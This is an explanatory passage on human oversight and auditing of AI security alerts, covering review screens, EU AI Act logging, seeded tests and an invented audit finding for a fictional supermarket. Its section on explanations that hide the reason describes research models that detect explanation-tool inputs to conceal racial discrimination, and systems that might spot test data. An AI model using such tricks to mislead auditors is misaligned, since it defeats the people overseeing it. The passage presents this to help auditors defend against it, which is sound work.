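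More recent experiments fit this account. Warren and colleagues had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or to do more research. Everyone could click to open the two source documents behind each verdict, and some also got a written explanation. People used 36% of the wrong verdicts, with no significant difference between those with and without explanations. The documents were the information they used most often, probably because they gave everyone the same easy way to check a verdict.

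Where the evidence is placed greatly affects whether people check it. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them, whereas 64% of these participants opened both documents for every claim. But the written explanations made people check less. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without the explanations and only about 56% of the time with them. An operator who reads a summary instead of watching the clip saves a few seconds, but won't notice when the summary is wrong.

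In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a display that gave people more detail but no way to check it. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw separate verdicts based on the photos alone and the specifications alone.

These extra verdicts led people to accept more of the right advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but reject less of the wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Both changes came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Disagreement, which might have served as a warning, had no effect. Written reasons slightly improved overall accuracy, again because people accepted more of the right advice, but there was no sign that they caught more errors.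 People with both kinds of help judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, whereas copying the AI would have got them to 75%.

Facewatch runs two algorithms on every match before a person looks at it. Telling the guard on screen that both algorithms agree might be similarly persuasive. Their agreement may well be informative, but less so if the algorithms were trained on similar photographs and make the same mistakes. The vendor can measure this by counting how often both are wrong about the same match.

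### Choosing by the seconds available

A **weapon alert** leaves the reviewer the least time, perhaps 15 seconds before the software passes it to a second reviewer. If the video is clear, the reviewer can judge it in a few seconds without an explanation, so adding one would save almost no time. The screen should loop a short clip around the flagged moment, with an enlarged view of the object and a live picture beside it. A heat map would cover the object the reviewer has to look at. A 40-word description takes about ten seconds to read, and the reviewer would then have to check it against the picture. If the video is unclear, explaining the score won't make it clearer, and the reviewer should phone the front desk.

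The reviewer of a **face match** in a shop has a minute or two, because the alert is of little use once the shopper has moved on. Judging a match is hard and no known explanation makes it easy, so the screen should help the reviewer compare the faces. It should show both faces at the same size, several frames from the camera, prompts to check particular features and the record of the original incident. After the reviewer has answered, the screen could show how often staff at that shop have confirmed alerts with similar scores. Heat maps are better left to the engineers. Once they have run the randomisation test on their own system, they can use the maps to look for patterns across hundreds of false matches, such as a tendency to match people by their caps.

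With an **account lock**, the software has usually acted already. The owner can't work in the meantime, but the reviewer has minutes or even hours, which is enough time to read the login record, both counterfactuals and the outcomes of similar cases. If a language model drafts a summary, each sentence should link to the log entry it relies on, and the reviewer should check the entries behind the reassuring sentences first. None of this proves who was at the laptop at 02:40, so the reviewer should call the owner on her registered number. If she confirms that the laptop is new and hers, the reviewer can unlock the account and register the device. The same login the following night would then score 0.20, and the system would let her in.

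## Records, explanations and tests for auditors

An operator has to decide whether a boy on the screen is holding a gun. An auditor, who usually arrives months later, has to check whether the system and its reviewers act properly across hundreds of alerts, and also to reconstruct a single decision that somebody disputes.

The first job needs numbers, because some faults show only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues give the example of unfairness between groups. The second job needs a record that the site made at the time. Many organisations have neither the numbers nor the record. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies asked to show human oversight often point to an organisational chart. As evidence, it would accept a named reviewer, that person's authority, the events that trigger intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened.

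### The record of one decision

The table shows a record of an alert at Store 12 of Orrin Foods, a fictional European supermarket chain whose ceiling cameras use a watchlist.

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, or its hash | Clip from camera 3, watchlist entry 417 | Run the match again |
| Software and threshold version | Matcher 5.2, threshold 0.925 | Tell an update from a mistake |
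| Score | 0.931 | Compare it with the new score |
| Explanation shown | Two photographs side by side | See what the reviewers saw |
| Reviewers | Staff 22 and 31 | Check their training and authority |
| Time spent | 4 seconds and 2 seconds | Find alerts that nobody examined |
| Decision | Both confirmed | Compare it with the outcome |
| Reason | "Same hairline" | Check it against the pictures |
| Downstream action | Guard asked shopper to leave, 14:05 | Find out who was affected |
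| Correction | Wrong person, apology given, 14:20 | Check that everyone received it |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A site that keeps only the hash can later confirm that a clip held by the police is the original, but it can't run the match again without the clip.

The site should save the explanation as it appeared on the screen. Software that approximates Shapley values by random sampling may produce different numbers when it is run again, and a language model may write a different sentence.

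The recorded review time and the stated reason both need cautious reading. A two-second review is good evidence that the reviewer didn't compare the faces properly, but taking ten seconds doesn't prove that they did. Reviewers may also believe the reason they give and be wrong, like the pilots who remembered signals that had never appeared.

AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, advises recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. Without the first, an auditor can't identify the overrides. In a separate guide to record-keeping, AESIA (2025) adds that the site should log who opens a record, when and from where. In one of its examples, the person who captures the records is not involved in developing or administering the system, which makes it harder for a team to hide its own mistakes.

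The record also has to show each time the alert passes from one person to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handoff between software agents. Handoffs between people need the same entries. At Kenwood High School, a log that ended with the reviewers' decision would have shown a correct cancellation within two minutes, but it would have left out the principal's later report to the school's officer, the officer's call to the precinct and the patrol's arrival.

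### What the AI Act requires sites to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, which includes a watchlist like Store 12's, the text in the European Commission's *Article 12* sets four minimum items:

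- the start and end of each period of use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

This minimum omits the score, the threshold and the software version. It includes who verified a match but not what each person decided, how long they looked or what the guard did next. An auditor with only these four items could not explain the wrong removal at Store 12. Meeting the article's general purposes arguably requires more, and AESIA's guide suggests recording the software version and settings, the confidence level, the camera and any errors.

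AESIA illustrates the four items with a face-recognition system that records employees' attendance. Under the Commission's later draft guidelines, such a system probably does not count as remote identification if employees step up to a sensor. The employer could still use AESIA's list as a model for its own records.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers. Because each party keeps only the logs it controls, a vendor may hold the scores while the shop holds the reviewers' decisions. Their contract should require each alert to have the same identifying number in both sets of logs.

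These duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. From then, if an audit gives deployers reason to consider that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) will require them to suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face will have to document each use in the case file and report on their use annually.

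CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging written mainly for providers, has sections on retention, privacy and the people who review a biometric match. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this standard nor its international counterpart was final.

Most account locks, office gates and weapon detectors probably fall outside these rules, but their operators still need records. Uber lost a court case in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't show what its reviewers in Kraków had done.

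### Keeping evidence and deleting faces

The logging duty requires a shop to keep the input data behind each match for at least six months. This includes pictures of shoppers whom the system matched wrongly.

The GDPR, by contrast, limits how long organisations may keep personal data, protects biometric data especially strictly and lets people request erasure. It makes exceptions for data needed to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Until December 2027, a shop can't cite the AI Act's logging duty as its reason for keeping facial data and needs another justification.

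Deleting all records quickly can hurt the person the deletion is meant to protect. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after police stopped them. By then, a site that deleted its logs after six months could have had none left to show a court. According to AESIA, a site must not destroy records involved in legal proceedings until somebody authorises it, and should document every deletion.

A reasonable compromise is for the shop to store pictures separately from the decision record. It would immediately delete pictures of faces that match nobody. It would let only auditors and complaint handlers open pictures that led to alerts, and delete those pictures after six months unless a complaint is open. It could keep the rest of the record for longer, with staff numbers instead of names. Nobody can rerun a match once the picture is deleted, so audits should take place at least twice a year.

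### Going through past alerts

The auditor should draw the sample from the system's event counter rather than from the incident reports, because reports leave out whatever staff didn't write down. Rite Aid's employees, for example, left about two-thirds of outcomes blank, which a sample of completed reports would not have shown. Gaps in the alert numbers also need an explanation.

The auditor next replays the sampled alerts by running each saved input through the software version and threshold in the record. The new score should match the recorded one, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the record is wrong or somebody changed the system without logging it. Vendors often retire old versions, so a customer should secure access to them in the contract.

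Someone who doesn't know the original decisions should then judge the same alerts. The auditor can use these judgements and any later evidence to compare how often the system wrongly flags people in each group, and how often reviewers then confirm the mistake.

Small samples make this comparison difficult. Suppose reviewers confirmed eight of 20 false matches of Black shoppers (40%) and three of 20 false matches of white shoppers (15%). Even if reviewers treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. With 100 false matches in each group, the same rates would be very strong evidence of a difference.

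The comparison also needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act, added in July 2026, lets deployers process such data exceptionally when strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and must not give other parties access. An outside auditor may therefore have to specify the calculation and watch the deployer's staff run it.

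If reviewers rely on explanations, the auditor should check whether they are stable by generating the explanation for the same alert several times, then again after a change that shouldn't matter, such as slightly brightening the picture. If the main reason given for a login's score changes from the device to the time of day when the explanation is regenerated, reviewers should not base a decision on that explanation.

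Auditors need to trace what happened after alerts were cancelled by picking some and asking every recipient, including the police dispatcher, when they learned of the cancellation and what they did. Auditors can also start with a list of police visits or removed shoppers and look for the confirmed alert behind each one. At Kenwood, this search would have found an armed response with no confirmed alert.

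Interviews come last, when the auditor knows what to ask about. A reviewer can sit at the real screen and talk through a past alert without being told how it ended. Useful questions include what happens after the reviewer presses "cancel" and what gets a colleague into trouble. The London face-matching experiment suggests that asking reviewers whether they trust the system is less useful.

### What a 2% override rate can mean

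The *override rate* is the share of alerts that reviewers cancel. Managers like it because software can count it automatically, but a low rate may mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve every alert.

In the terms of the cost rule, where *p* is the precision of the alerts, *a* the share of false alerts that reviewers cancel and *b* the share of true alerts they wrongly cancel, the override rate is

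*o* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

Very different combinations give the same result. The table compares two invented sites with 1,000 alerts each. Reviewers at the first site examine the alerts, while reviewers at the second cancel 2% of their alerts at random.

| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| False alerts cancelled | 18 | 6 |
| True alerts cancelled | 2 | 14 |
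| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| False alerts confirmed | 2 | 294 |

An auditor can tell careful reviewers from careless ones with a *seeded test*, which places alerts with known answers in the queue. If the auditor adds 60 false alerts at each site, the careful reviewers should identify about 54 as false and the careless ones about one.

Once the auditor has used the test to estimate *a* and *b*, they can also calculate the system's precision from the override rate, using *p* = (*a* − *o*) / (*a* − *b*). For the careful reviewers, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is about 0.002, so *p* is 98%. For the careless reviewers, *a* and *b* are both 0.02, so the formula divides zero by zero and their override rate gives no information about the system.

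High override rates have the same problem. A reviewer who cancelled every weapon alert in the million-event example would be right 91% of the time and would catch all 60 seeded false alerts. The auditor therefore has to seed true alerts too, and for weapon alerts these matter more than the false ones.

### Sixty test alerts

If reviewers catch all 60 seeded false alerts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 5% of such alerts, but can't rule out a miss rate of 4%. Reviewers who miss a share *q* of such alerts have a (1 − *q*)^60 chance of catching 60 in a row, which is 5% when *q* is 4.9%.

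If reviewers miss nothing, the upper limit on their failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To show a failure rate below 10%, they have to catch 29 out of 29, and to show one below 1%, 299 out of 299. With one miss in 60 tests, the upper limit is about 8%, and with three misses it is about 12%.

These figures describe the whole group of reviewers. If 12 people share the 60 alerts, each gets five, and someone who catches all five could still be missing up to 45% of such alerts. An employer shouldn't use such a result to certify or discipline an individual.

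The calculation also assumes that the test alerts resemble real ones and that reviewers can't recognise them as tests. Every reviewer would score well on obvious mismatches, but the false alerts that pass a strict threshold are lookalikes, which Edakoth and colleagues found much harder to catch. For test alerts, a site can reuse its own past false alerts or photograph volunteers who look alike.

Auditors who wait for real mistakes instead of seeding them will collect them slowly, because accurate systems produce few. The Western Australian police trial had nine wrong alerts in 132 days. At that rate, collecting 60 would take more than two years.

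Running such tests in a live queue is disputed. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs, but only in a test environment because it fears that a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. That danger is serious if a test alert could send armed police to a school. However, people who know they are in a test probably look harder than they would on a normal night shift. A shop can reasonably add test alerts to its live queue if the software blocks every one before it reaches a guard. For weapon alerts, a site that can't guarantee such a block should use a copy of the queue and mix the test alerts with recorded real ones.

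A site with ten alerts a year also needs a separate test session, because 60 test alerts would swamp the real ones.

### Explanations that hide the reason

A vendor accused of discrimination may offer attributions showing that race had no influence on its scores. An auditor shouldn't accept these as proof, because Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated while producing explanations that looked harmless.

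LIME and SHAP are two popular attribution methods. Both alter an input many times and record how the output changes to work out which features mattered. Many of the altered inputs look unlike any real person's data. Slack and colleagues trained a program to detect these inputs and combined it with two models. The program sent real people's data to a model that judged people by race and the artificial inputs to one that used an irrelevant feature, so the explanations could hide the use of race.

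In an experiment that tried to fool explanation tools using data on criminal defendants, LIME typically ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important. SHAP could also be fooled, but less easily.

Other methods have similar weaknesses. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers so that their heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, with little loss of accuracy. Slack and colleagues (2021) showed that a model can give two groups equally demanding counterfactual explanations, yet a tiny change to the input can give one group a much easier way to get a different outcome.

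These are demonstrations by researchers, and they don't show that any security vendor does this. Honest vendors can mislead auditors too, because attribution methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that data scientists regularly encountered such disagreements and had no principled way to resolve them. Even a single method can produce different results. In the refused login, the device accounted for most of the score from one starting point and none from another. A vendor who chooses the method and starting point after seeing the results can choose the ones that make its system look best, so the auditor should fix both beforehand.

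Comparing outcomes is much harder to cheat than checking explanations, because a model that discriminates has to treat real people differently, which shows in their outcomes. The auditor should use recorded traffic for the comparison, since a system designed to cheat might detect specially made test data.

### Models that an auditor can read

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use models people can understand directly. A separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

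This argument applies well to account locks. The four-cell table of login scores in the previous section is an interpretable model, so an auditor can read every possible outcome in it, including the loophole for a thief who waits until morning. A real system could add up points for 20 inputs and list the few combinations that count extra.

A readable model may be easier to evade if attackers learn how it works. Security staff can limit this risk by showing the model to auditors without publishing it, although insiders could still leak it. A simple model may also adapt less well to new kinds of attack. A buyer can ask the vendor to test a readable model and an unreadable one on the same past logins, and should accept the unreadable one only if it is clearly more accurate.

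The argument is weaker for images. An image of a face or a gun consists of millions of pixel values, and no short list of rules about pixels would mean anything to an auditor. *This Looks Like That* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses this problem with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training examples. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. But Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that the network's similarity scores can differ from human judgments, and that compression effects people barely notice could change those scores. A guard shown which facial features the network matched would still have to compare them.

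For such systems, testing is usually better evidence than explanation. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly recommends rigorous validation over explanations of individual decisions in medicine. After warning the police, school staff could carry replica guns, phones and umbrellas past the cameras when the building is empty, in daylight and at dusk. A shop could put volunteers on a test watchlist and have them walk in wearing caps.

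These tests measure misses, which don't appear in alert logs. If the system detects all 60 replicas, the miss rate under those conditions is probably below 5%. It could be much higher in rain or in a crowded corridor, so the audit report should state the test conditions. The shop still has to give refused shoppers a reason, which these tests don't provide.

### An audit finding for Store 12

The following finding is invented, like the store.

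> **Finding 3: Reviewers at Store 12 confirm most false matches**
>
> Orrin Foods requires two employees to compare the faces independently before a guard approaches anyone. From 1 May to 31 October 2026, reviewers at Store 12 cancelled 13 (2%) of the system's 640 alerts. The store told head office that the system is therefore 98% accurate, but our tests don't support this. From August to October, we used photographs of volunteers to add 60 false matches and 20 correct ones to the live queue, and the software blocked these alerts before they reached a guard. Reviewers confirmed all 20 correct matches and 47 of the 60 false ones (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 87%). If they treat real alerts the same way, about 60 of the 640 were false and reviewers confirmed about 47 of those. We also drew 60 confirmed alerts at random. The store had deleted the pictures for nine, against company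 policy. The other 51 reproduced their recorded scores, but a trained facial examiner concluded that four showed two different people. Guards had asked two of those four shoppers to leave. This sample suggests about 49 wrong confirmations in six months, though the true number could be from 20 to 115. The second reviewer can see the first reviewer's answer and typically takes two seconds, and three of the five reviewers we interviewed described the second check as "countersigning". Guards should stop removing people because of a match until the store passes a retest. The vendor should hide the first answer until the second reviewer has responded, and the store should correct its records of the two removals and keep pictures for the full six months. The head of security is responsible for completing this by 15 January 2027. To pass the retest, reviewers must confirm at least 18 of 20 correct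 matches and no more than one of 60 new false ones, which would put their failure rate on false matches below 8% with 95% confidence. The store manager accepts these changes but thinks our test pairs were harder than real alerts. If so, our first estimate is too high, but the second is unaffected because it comes from real alerts.
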